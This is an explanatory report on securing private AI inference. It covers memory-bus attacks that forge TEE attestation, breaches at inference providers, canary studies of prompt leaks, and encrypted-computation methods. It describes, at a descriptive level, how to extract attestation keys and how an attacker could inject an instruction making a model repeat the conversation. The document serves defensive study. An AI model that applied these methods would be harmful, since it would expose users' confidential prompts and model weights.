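| 1 | benign | 7C19 |
| 2 | malignant | E502 |
| 3 | benign | 7C19 |
| 4 | benign | 7C19 |

An attacker who taps the bus cannot decrypt the ciphertext 7C19, but can see that patients 1, 3 and 4 have the same result because their ciphertexts match. If the attacker knows patient 1's result, they also know the results of patients 3 and 4. "Benign" would have a different ciphertext at address 41, so the attacker has to build a separate dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for each address.

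Cryptographic keys can leak the same way. When software signs a message, it uses a secret random number, and it often processes that number a few bits at a time by fetching entries from a small table. If the table has 16 entries, an attacker who identifies which one the software fetched learns 4 bits, and 64 such lookups reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows that number and has the signature can calculate the signing key.

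The memory encryption also does not guarantee freshness, meaning that data read from memory is the latest version. Suppose address 40 holds "benign", encrypted as 7C19, and an attacker copies that ciphertext. If the program later writes "malignant" to address 40 and the attacker puts 7C19 back, the processor decrypts it as "benign" without detecting the change.

Adding a counter n that rises with every write would address both problems:

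C = E(K, A, n, P)

Patients 1 and 3 would then have different ciphertexts. A checksum that also depends on n would let the processor reject an old copy. But a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, far too many for the processor to store their counters on the chip. The counters have to go into memory, where they need protection themselves, and checking them slows down every read. Intel removed the counters from SGX as part of a change that, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), was meant to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

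### BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) read the unencrypted addresses on an SGX machine's memory bus and inferred confidential data from the pattern of accesses. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment, but later attacks cost much less.

BadRAM (2024) alters a small chip on the memory module instead of tapping the bus. This chip reports the module's size to the processor. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers made it report twice the real size. The processor then had two addresses for the same place in memory, and an attacker could use the second to bypass the protection on the first. The researchers could replay old ciphertext, tamper with AMD's ownership table and defeat SEV-SNP's attestation. The attack doesn't always require physical access,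 because the chip is unlocked on some modules and privileged software can change it.

AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that the attestation report includes the result. A key management service can therefore refuse machines that have not passed the check.

Battering RAM (2025) bypassed start-up checks of this kind with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The board behaves normally while the server starts. It can later redirect protected addresses at the flip of a switch, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). On SGX machines, this gave the researchers read and write access to protected memory. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack shows that the hardware remains exposed despite the software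 fixes for BadRAM.

WireTap, published around the same time, only observes memory traffic. It uses the dictionary method to extract an SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rates as fully trusted. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the two interposers cost $50 to $1,000.

Battering RAM and WireTap work only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025 by much of the WireTap team, extended the listening attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. On a fully updated Intel server, they extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor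 from reading encrypted memory, but it does not hide the signals on the wires.

| Attack | Chips affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Under $10 | Replay of encrypted memory, false SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; a breach of SEV-SNP |
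| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

### What a forged report means for a GPU

TEE.fail defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU's report comes from the same machine. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, which let them present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran GPU workloads without any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

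The diagnostic company could therefore release its key to an ordinary machine whose owner could read the weights, and the hospital could send patient records to the same machine.

Chuang and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a key leaked from one machine to sign false reports on any processor. An attacker could therefore buy a server and extract its key at home, without entering the cloud provider's building. The attacker would still need to obtain the encrypted weights or divert the hospital's connection, but an intruder in the provider's network may be able to do either.

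### Dropping writes to DDR5 memory

The TEE.fail attack only observed memory traffic, and its equipment had to slow down the memory bus. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer with $159 worth of parts that makes a memory module discard a write without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. In the toy example, the program writes "malignant" for patient 2, the module discards the write, and the program reads back the "benign" left over from patient 1.

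In the DDRop attack on a TDX server, researchers dropped the writes that prepare a new table of memory addresses. This let a virtual machine they controlled access any address in memory. In TDX's default mode, they used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation looked unchanged. They also replaced their own virtual machine's launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the hardware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. DDRop also affects SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated the forged attestation on TDX.

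### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no replay protection against someone with physical access, and that it stated this limit in 2021. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks.

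Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly point out that vendors sell confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. They list three ways to get a device into a server: a technician could install it, someone could plant it during delivery, or a government could compel access.

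The vendors did disclose the limit, but it conflicts with what the industry has led buyers to expect. The Confidential Computing Consortium's own list of attacks in scope includes tapping the connections between chips, with the aim of making such attacks uneconomic. A $159 device does not meet that aim. How much this matters depends on whom the buyer fears:

| Adversary | Likely access | Protection from current hardware |
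|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the server | A program on the same processor | Good, apart from side channels |
| An intruder with an administrator's password | The hypervisor, from a distance | Good if the provider has installed current firmware |
| A technician working with such an intruder | The hypervisor and the memory modules | Weak |
| The cloud provider, or a state that can compel it | Everything, for as long as it takes | Weak |
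| A customer that runs a closed model on its own premises | Everything, for as long as it takes | Weak |

The vendors' position is reasonable for a hospital that mainly fears hackers. Most hackers never get near the server, and a technician with a memory interposer also needs control of the host's software. The position is much less reasonable for a hospital that fears the provider or the government of the country where the server is. Confidential mode still makes spying harder for the provider or government, because someone has to install a device in a particular server instead of typing a command. But the hospital cannot verify from an attestation that nobody has installed one.

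The company's model is most vulnerable when it runs at customers' own sites. A dishonest customer has sole access to the machine for months, and the weights may be worth millions of times the price of an interposer. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a machine at home if its attestation is valid.

### Firmware updates and security versions

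Firmware updates can fix mistakes such as those behind BadRAM and Mior. After a fix, the maker raises the firmware's security version number, and the company's key management service can refuse reports with a lower number. But the customer has to wait for others to deliver the fix. AMD's first firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Each server maker then has to adapt it and each cloud provider install it.

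AMD ties the version number to the key that signs the attestation report. In simplified form, the chip derives the secret for each version by hashing the secret for the next one:

secret(v − 1) = H(secret(v))

Firmware at version 10 can calculate the secret for version 9 but cannot reverse the hash to get version 11's secret. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate new firmware. The chain of hashes starts from a root secret in the chip, and the firmware should never have access to that root secret.

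Shen and Qin extracted that root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, using software alone. This let them forge a report for any firmware version, including versions that had fixed the flaw they exploited. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That reply does not address the finding, because AMD introduced versioned keys to keep flaws in old firmware from endangering newer versions. A cautious company would have its key management service reject all Milan chips.

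### Stronger memory protection

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine in its current chips through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

Recent Xeon chips offer TDX's keyed checksum in a setting called cryptographic integrity. It helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and it would have stopped DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. It did not stop the researchers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because that data was encrypted under a key their machine could use. The checksum also does not hide repeated ciphertext, so an attacker who only observes memory traffic can still build a dictionary matching ciphertext to plaintext.

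WireTap suggests several other measures, which SecurityWeek lists. Software could add random data to each block that holds a secret, so that identical secrets no longer look the same. This is practical for a signing key but would waste a lot of memory for a large model. Running the memory bus faster would hinder cheap listening equipment, but DDRop already works at the full speed of DDR5. The attestation software could also encrypt the signature in each report, since an attacker needs the signature to calculate the key.

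Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. The switch alone would not solve the problem, because TDX also encrypts memory deterministically.

Placing the memory in the same package as the processor, as NVIDIA does with the high-bandwidth memory on its GPUs, makes the wires between them much harder to reach. But a package holds less memory than a row of modules, and the owner cannot add more later. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is also protecting some of its chips against physical tampering. Amir's example is Versal, a family of programmable chips, not the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. Protecting the chip would also not stop someone from putting a board between the processor and a memory module.

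### Guarded sites and known locations

If the hardware cannot resist physical attack, the provider has to keep attackers away from it. The provider can lock the servers in cages, film everyone who opens one, require technicians to work in pairs and fit seals that show when someone has opened a case. RAND's higher security levels require physical protection as well as a TEE. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, so even brief access is a risk. Seals help only if someone inspects them, and they do not reveal a device installed before the server arrived. Unless an outside auditor checks these measures, the hospital is again relying on the provider's word.

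An ordinary attestation does not reveal whether the server is in a guarded building. This matters for attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of web traffic and was studied by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the user noticing, because the protocol checks the software but not which server is running it. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects real systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

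The company can reduce this risk by keeping a list of approved processors. Each chip has its own certificate, and Intel says that a platform's owner can use these certificates to show which machines it controls. If the provider vouches for the chips in its guarded buildings, the company's key management service can refuse all others. A key extracted from a server elsewhere would then be useless, so the attacker would have to tamper with a listed machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a recognised cloud.

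A list of chips and their locations shows where a chip should be, but not whether someone has since put an interposer board under its memory. The list also relies on the provider to report which chips are in the building. If a government orders the provider to install an interposer in a listed server, the location check will still pass.

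## Failures in the software and its operation

In the autumn of 2026, intruders broke into Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell private inference, and a researcher found a gap in the encryption of a third service, Venice. Phala had a server running in a development mode, NEAR AI had an administrative function with no password, and at Venice a key was sent outside the encryption. None of the three incidents required an interposer or a flaw in a chip. A study of AI providers in general revealed the Phala breach.

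### Two million planted secrets

From July to November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canary tokens, which are secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists keys to an empty Amazon account, passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. Moore put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If somebody tried one of the Amazon keys, Moore could look up which prompt had contained it, when the prompt was sent and to which provider.

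Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported break-ins at three providers without naming them. The news digest *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) gives the details. All three companies learned of the break-ins only when the researchers told them. At one, the intruder had taken every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the keys in those requests within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy a prompt as it arrives, before the provider deletes it.

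Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Some online marketplaces pass each request to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and a seller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. The sellers Moore traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the planted passwords on the researchers' test servers. A Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from more than half the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

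An earlier study at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 428 routers, which are services that forward requests to AI models. According to the blog post *9 Out of 428 LLM API Routers Are Injecting Malicious Code*, 17 of them, or 4%, accessed Amazon keys the researchers had planted, and nine inserted malicious code into the models' answers. Most of the routers were free services from public communities, so these rates probably don't apply to established companies.

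Canaries can only give a minimum estimate of theft, because a thief who wanted the hospital's patient records and ignored the Amazon keys would have left no trace. Canaries can also leave doubt about who leaked a prompt, because a provider may forward requests to another company, and each company that handles a request can read it in full. A login with a planted password is much stronger evidence of a leak than a visit to a planted web address, which may come from an automatic scanner.

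### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

Moore published on 19 November, and OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many companies that run models, responded three days later. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of breaches. OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems.

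OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests and check whether providers secretly pass requests to others. Both steps are sensible, and they suggest that it could previously verify little. As of 1 December, it had not named the three providers it had removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Customers who reached those providers by another route therefore had to rely on the providers to tell them. OpenRouter links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and says that not every affected provider has published one. The title of Together's notice refers to prompts from June and July, so at least some of that leak predates Moore's first canary.

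MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically visited some of them. It did this even when customers had marked the requests for zero retention. This matters because a private web address can itself work as a password. MiniMax turned off the monitoring on the affected routes, deleted the addresses and said it had found no other disclosure in the requests it examined. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told people who had used three of them on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked.

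A working TEE would have stopped several of these leaks, since a reseller that handles only ciphertext has no readable text to log. But Miller reports that one of the three providers OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in TEEs. TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so he considers them overrepresented among the three. That compares a share of traffic with a count of providers, and one company is too few to support a conclusion about the rate. The case does show that customers who bought private inference were among those affected.

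### Phala: a server in development mode

Programmers often give their software a development mode that skips security checks so they can test it on an ordinary laptop. Miller found that the breached server at Phala was running in such a mode while it handled customers' requests. The intruder also needed access to Phala's network and got it through the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Because the checks were off, the intruder could access prompts that a TEE should have kept confidential. Miller concludes that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

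Whether an attestation could have revealed the problem depends on what the mode skipped. If the server was running outside a TEE, it had no hardware to sign a genuine report, and any client that required one would have refused to send a prompt. If it was running inside a TEE with some checks disabled, the report would have been genuine. The client would then have detected the problem only if the measurement covered that setting and the client's list of accepted measurements excluded the resulting value.

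Most of Phala's customers probably never checked the attestation. The aggregator OpenRouter supplied most of its traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, when the traffic stopped. Someone who sends an ordinary request through an aggregator has no encrypted connection to the TEE, so their own software cannot check the attestation and withhold the prompt if the check fails.

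Phala also had a warning from Steve Phillips, an open-source developer who had earlier reported similar problems, in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in development mode. Phala has since published a preliminary incident report, then a detailed one, which is more than some of the affected providers have done. But Phala sells verification as a replacement for trust and failed to run that verification on its own servers.

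### NEAR AI: a break-in inside the TEE

NEAR AI, another seller of private inference, had the TEE switched on. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source model server, to run code on one inference server and reached other systems from there.

Miller describes three faults that had to coincide. One of SGLang's administrative functions, meant for updating a model's weights, could run code contained in data it received. SGLang relies on the operator to protect such functions with a password, and NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that decrypts requests and passes them to the model server, should have kept outsiders from reaching the function, but a bug let a request through. The intruder used this route sometime between 6 and 8 November.

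| What the intruder reached | Extent, according to NEAR AI |
|---|---|
| Requests in progress on one server, including confidential ones | The intruder could have observed them on 8 November |
| Account details behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired | About 100 users: names, email addresses and some balances |
| AI agents on an old system outside the TEE | 18 agents: chat histories, settings and logs |
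| Customers' access keys, exposed in logs | Two customers |

Attestation could not have detected the attack in progress, because the intruder took over approved software after launch. Anyone who read the configuration files, which NEAR AI publishes, could have seen the weakness beforehand and used attestation to confirm that those files were in use.

NEAR AI published its report on 9 November, the day after the attack, and acknowledged that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". It fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced credentials and reported the vulnerability to SGLang's developers. But NEAR AI blamed only SGLang. Its report doesn't mention the missing password or the bug in the proxy, both of which were NEAR AI's own mistakes. It also limits the exposure of live requests to 8 November, although the attack may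 have begun two days earlier. NEAR AI says it completed a full forensic review, but one day is little time for that, and elsewhere in the report it describes its findings as those of the investigation "to date".

### What the volunteer reviewers saw

An outside company, teemoon, came close to preventing the attack. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. In its published reviews, teemoon noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside access to them. It later acknowledged that the reviews had missed both steps of the attack: one of the functions could run code, and the proxy had a bug.

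The omission is understandable. The missing password did no harm as long as the proxy worked, and it looked much like the other untidy settings that a reviewer finds in any large system. To see the danger, a reviewer had to study what each function in SGLang did with its input and then test the proxy with unusual requests. This takes far longer than reading a configuration file, and teemoon had a new image to review every few days.

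The usual method of review is also designed for a different attacker, a dishonest operator. As Miller describes it, a reviewer collects the attestation evidence and looks for places where the host could change what runs, or what the program can reach, without the attestation showing it. This works well against a dishonest operator, but NEAR AI's intruder was an outsider who sent a request to approved software, so there was no gap in the chain of attestation for a reviewer to find.

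Teemoon's work was possible because the code was open source. In a closed service, only the staff could have seen that the password was missing. But someone still needs the time and skill to find flaws in published code, and the operator has to act on what they find. NEAR AI still had no password in November, three months after teemoon published the problem. Attackers can read the same code and reviews, and Miller says that AI tools have contributed to the recent wave of attacks on inference providers.

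### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice is a reseller whose app offers end-to-end encryption to models that run in other companies' TEEs. When NEAR AI presented its work with Venice, it promised users that "instead of trusting the system, you can verify it". KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies run the models that others resell, found that this promise was not fully true.

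The user's app encrypts the question to the TEE's key, and it must also tell the TEE which key to encrypt the answer with. In Venice's format, this second key is sent unprotected alongside the encrypted question, and Venice's server rewrites that part of every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers. KTibow adds that such an attacker could also insert an instruction to repeat the conversation so far, so that the answer would reveal the questions too.

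Venice's users were exposed to this attack, but Miller reports no evidence that anyone has carried it out. Attestation would not have helped them, because the TEE was genuine and ran the published code, which was designed to encrypt the answer to whatever key arrived.

The exchange described earlier for the hospital avoids the problem because the keys for the question and the answer come from one shared secret. If the host replaced the hospital's public value A with its own to redirect the answer, the TEE would calculate a different secret, fail to decrypt the question and return an error.

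Four volunteer reviews had examined Venice's encryption since March, and all of them missed the flaw. Miller acknowledges writing one, and Juraj Bednar, a Slovak programmer, wrote two more. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only one time in 16. But the reviews were probably not independent, because reviewers who look at the same code with the same questions tend to overlook the same things. A fifth review of that kind would have added less than an independent one.

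### Checks that would have helped

Each of the three services failed in a different place, so no single check would have covered them all:

| Check | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse debug and development modes | Yes, if the attestation covers the setting | No | No |
| Verify the attestation in the user's own software | Probably | No: the software was the approved version | No: the TEE was genuine |
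| Remove unneeded software from the TEE | No | Yes | No |
| Tie every key to the attested exchange | No | No | Yes |

The hospital's software should reject any report with the hardware's debug flag set, but a development mode in the provider's program doesn't set that flag. It is safer for the provider to leave that mode's bypass out of the production image. Then no setting can turn it on, and an image that contains it has a different measurement.

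The hospital's own software has to do the verification, because a reseller that verifies on the hospital's behalf is one more company to trust. It also has to verify every time. *Is private inference real yet?*, a page of automated checks on such services, recorded that one Venice model whose name began with "e2ee", for end-to-end encryption, had no attestation available. Two other checks on the page timed out. These may have been temporary faults, but an app that ignored them and sent the prompt anyway would have had no protection. The page also warns that a service can pass its checks without being private from end to end. For example, NEAR AI's gateway used to find its servers through an address that the operator could rewrite. Changes in March and April removed that address and made the gateway verify each server before using it. The page says these changes narrowed the gap but did not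 close it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise putting only necessary software in the TEE. This advice applies closely to the NEAR AI case, because a server that loads its weights once, at start-up, does not need a function that replaces them. The intruder then gained access to other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure through one inference server, which suggests that a program that reads confidential prompts should also have few network connections and no credentials for anything else.

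The most obvious gap is the lack of professional audits. In 2025, the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, a software layer that NEAR AI's and Phala's services run on and that Venice's encryption therefore depends on. Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software, and of no bug bounty (a standing reward for reporting flaws) that covers a private inference provider. An audit of dstack would not have examined NEAR AI's password settings or its proxy. Annual audits would also be too infrequent for a provider that releases dozens of images in a few months.

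A provider could make frequent audits affordable by separating the proxy and the code that handles keys from the model server. The proxy and key-handling code are small and change slowly, so an auditor can read all of it and try to break it. The model server is large and changes constantly. If it can communicate only with the proxy, its flaws are harder to reach, and an intruder who gets in has no easy way to send prompts out. The auditor also has to test the system as deployed, with its real settings, because a review of dstack alone would have missed two of these three failures.

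NEAR AI now says it treats its inference software and the services around the TEE "with the same rigor as the enclave itself". In its incident report, the company does not commit to an outside audit or a bug bounty.

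## Computing on encrypted data without trusted hardware

A TEE has to decrypt the hospital's question before the model can process it, so a flaw in the chip or the model server can expose the question. Two branches of cryptography avoid that step. Homomorphic encryption lets the cloud provider calculate with ciphertexts it cannot decrypt. Secure multi-party computation splits every number among several parties so no party can read it alone. With either method, the hospital no longer has to trust the provider's chips, and a device on the memory bus would record nothing useful. But both usually make language models thousands of times slower, whereas a TEE reduces throughput by between about 1% and a third.

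### Adding two encrypted numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption needs only ordinary arithmetic. The hospital chooses a secret key, p = 100,003. To encrypt a number m below 100, it picks random numbers r and q and calculates

c = m + 100r + pq

To decrypt, it divides c by p and keeps the last two digits of the remainder. The term 100r, called noise, makes the key harder to guess.

| | m | r | q | Ciphertext |
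|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 2 | 57 | 5,700,374 |
| Second number | 4 | 1 | 83 | 8,300,353 |
| Sum, calculated by the provider | | | | 14,000,727 |

The hospital divides the sum by p and gets a remainder of 307. The last two digits, 07, are the answer to 3 + 4, which the provider computed without seeing either number.

Multiplication also works, but only a limited number of times. The product of the two ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 203 × 104 = 21,112, which gives the correct answer, 12. If the provider multiplies by the second ciphertext again, the noise becomes larger than the key, so the remainder is 95,585 and the hospital reads 85 instead of 48.

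Real schemes use far larger numbers and have the same problem. Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and allows a fixed number of multiplications in a row. The server must then refresh the ciphertext with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which does not reveal the data. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) could do 13 multiplications in a row between refreshes, and each refresh took 368 milliseconds on an H100. It needed 1,072 refreshes to produce one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights.

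### Multiplying by a shared secret weight

In multi-party computation, the hospital and the company can each hold a random share of every number, as *SecureRouter* (2026) describes. For example, if sums wrap around at 100, the number 6 can be split into the shares 41 and 65, because 41 + 65 = 106 counts as 6. One share alone reveals nothing about the number. To add two numbers, each party adds its own shares of them.

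To multiply, the parties need a "Beaver triple", which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. They receive shares of the triple in advance, without learning the numbers.

| | Value | Hospital's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, from the prompt | 6 | 41 | 65 |
| w, a weight | 7 | 88 | 19 |
| a | 4 | 62 | 42 |
| b | 5 | 94 | 11 |
| c = ab | 20 | 71 | 49 |

The parties combine their shares to reveal d = x − a = 2 and e = w − b = 2. The company cannot get x from d without knowing a, and the hospital cannot get w from e without knowing b. Since

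xw = c + db + ea + de,

the hospital calculates 71 + 2 × 94 + 2 × 62 + 4 = 387, which wraps to 87. The company calculates 49 + 2 × 11 + 2 × 42 = 155, which wraps to 55. Together the shares make 142, or 42, which is 6 × 7.

Each multiplication uses up one triple and requires the parties to exchange messages. The triples can come from an outside dealer, or the parties can generate them with more cryptography. Using a dealer makes the computation faster, but if the dealer secretly helped the company, the company could read the prompt.

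### Why transformers are hard

Without encryption, language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which both methods can do. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They found that the slow steps under encryption are softmax, normalisation and the activation functions, which take little time on an ordinary GPU.

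Softmax turns a list of scores z into fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

CKKS offers neither exponentials nor division, so programmers approximate them with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates e^x. At x = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the true 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Staying accurate over a wider range of inputs requires a polynomial of higher degree, and therefore more multiplications and bootstrapping.

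Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are much larger than the rest. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these outliers by rotating the data, which can turn (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5). The rotation can be built into the model's weights in advance, so it need not add any computation on encrypted data.

Another approach combines two encryption schemes. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) computes the exponentials in CKKS but switches to TFHE for the division. TFHE can evaluate any function by looking it up in an encrypted table, but it handles only one number at a time. For a softmax over 1,024 scores, CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds, TFHE alone took 57.9 seconds, and the combination took 22.2 seconds.

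Multi-party computation can calculate these functions more directly, but each one takes several rounds of messages. The delay is tolerable between machines in one building but much longer between a hospital and a distant data centre.

Generating text adds a difficulty, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next. In most homomorphic systems, the hospital would have to decrypt the scores, choose the token and send it back encrypted for each token in the answer. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses the token under encryption, so the hospital can go offline until the answer is ready. Letting the hospital choose instead would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time.

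### The best results so far

The first five rows of this table use homomorphic encryption, and the last uses two-party computation combined with it.

| System | Model | Processing the prompt | Each new token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE (November 2026) | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 s | Not reported | Eight RTX PRO 6000 |
| THEMIS (September 2026) | Llama-3-8B | 366 s | Not reported | One H100 |
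| ROSETTA (September 2026) | Llama-3-8B | Not reported | 5.2–6.8 min | One A100 |
| Park and colleagues (January 2026) | Llama-2-7B | 85 s | 33 s | Eight RTX 4090 |
| Kanpak and Unat (October 2026) | GPT-2 small | 77 min | 9 min | One H100 |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | Not separated | 14 min, 5.6 GB exchanged | Processors only |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with 128 encrypted tokens, about 100 words. So did Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built THEMIS, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. The BumbleBee figures come from Das and colleagues.

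An ordinary A100 could produce a token from an 8-billion-weight model in about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time it needs to read 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. ROSETTA is therefore about 30,000 times slower and would take more than 17 hours to produce a 200-token answer. BumbleBee would take almost two days and exchange over a terabyte of data.

These systems are hard to rank. Das and colleagues compared the 62 systems in pairs and found matching assumptions in only one of the 1,891 pairs. The figure for ROSETTA is a sum of separate measurements of parts of the model. Reported speeds also depend heavily on the test. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU, but ROSETTA's developers rebuilt Cachemir, ran it on an A100 and measured more than eight minutes.

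Park and colleagues' 33-second result also depends on encrypting only the last 128 tokens of an input that can be up to 4,096 tokens long. The hospital could leave medical guidelines unencrypted and protect a short question about a patient, but a full patient record would not fit in the encrypted part. In conference slides, Park and colleagues now report 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each later token, on eight RTX 5090 GPUs. That would be about 100 times slower than ordinary inference, but fast enough for some real uses. The slides include no accuracy figures for this result, so it needs confirmation.

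Accuracy is a smaller problem than speed. ROSETTA raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.6%, while an older way of combining the same two schemes raised it by 30%. But rare failures may not show up in an average, and a polynomial can be badly wrong outside the range its designers chose. Fan and colleagues set their ranges using general English text and added safety margins because they could not guarantee that every input would stay within them. An unusual medical record might fall outside these ranges, and the server could not detect the error because it cannot read the encrypted result.

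The largest model run in a conventional system has 13 billion weights, a record SIGMA set in 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. SIGMA took 38 seconds per token, but a dealer first had to supply 419 gigabytes of keys for each query. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-weight model would need 1.4 terabytes of keys.

Progress has been much faster for small models that classify text. BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, could sort radiology reports by urgency. In 2025, running it on encrypted data took 602 seconds on an A100. *Cerium* (2025) cut this to 66 seconds, and You et al. cut it to 24.6 seconds. A hospital that can wait half a minute for each report could already use homomorphic encryption for this task.

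### Who can see the weights

A system that hides the prompt may still expose the model's weights. In THEMIS, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues state that the system does not protect them. If the diagnostic company ran its model this way on a rented server, the cloud provider could copy the weights. ROSETTA is designed to keep the weights secret, but only from the client.

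If the company encrypted its weights under the hospital's public key, the cloud provider could read neither the weights nor the prompts. But multiplying two ciphertexts is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, and the hospital could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file.

| Method | Who cannot read the prompt | Who cannot read the weights | Main assumption |
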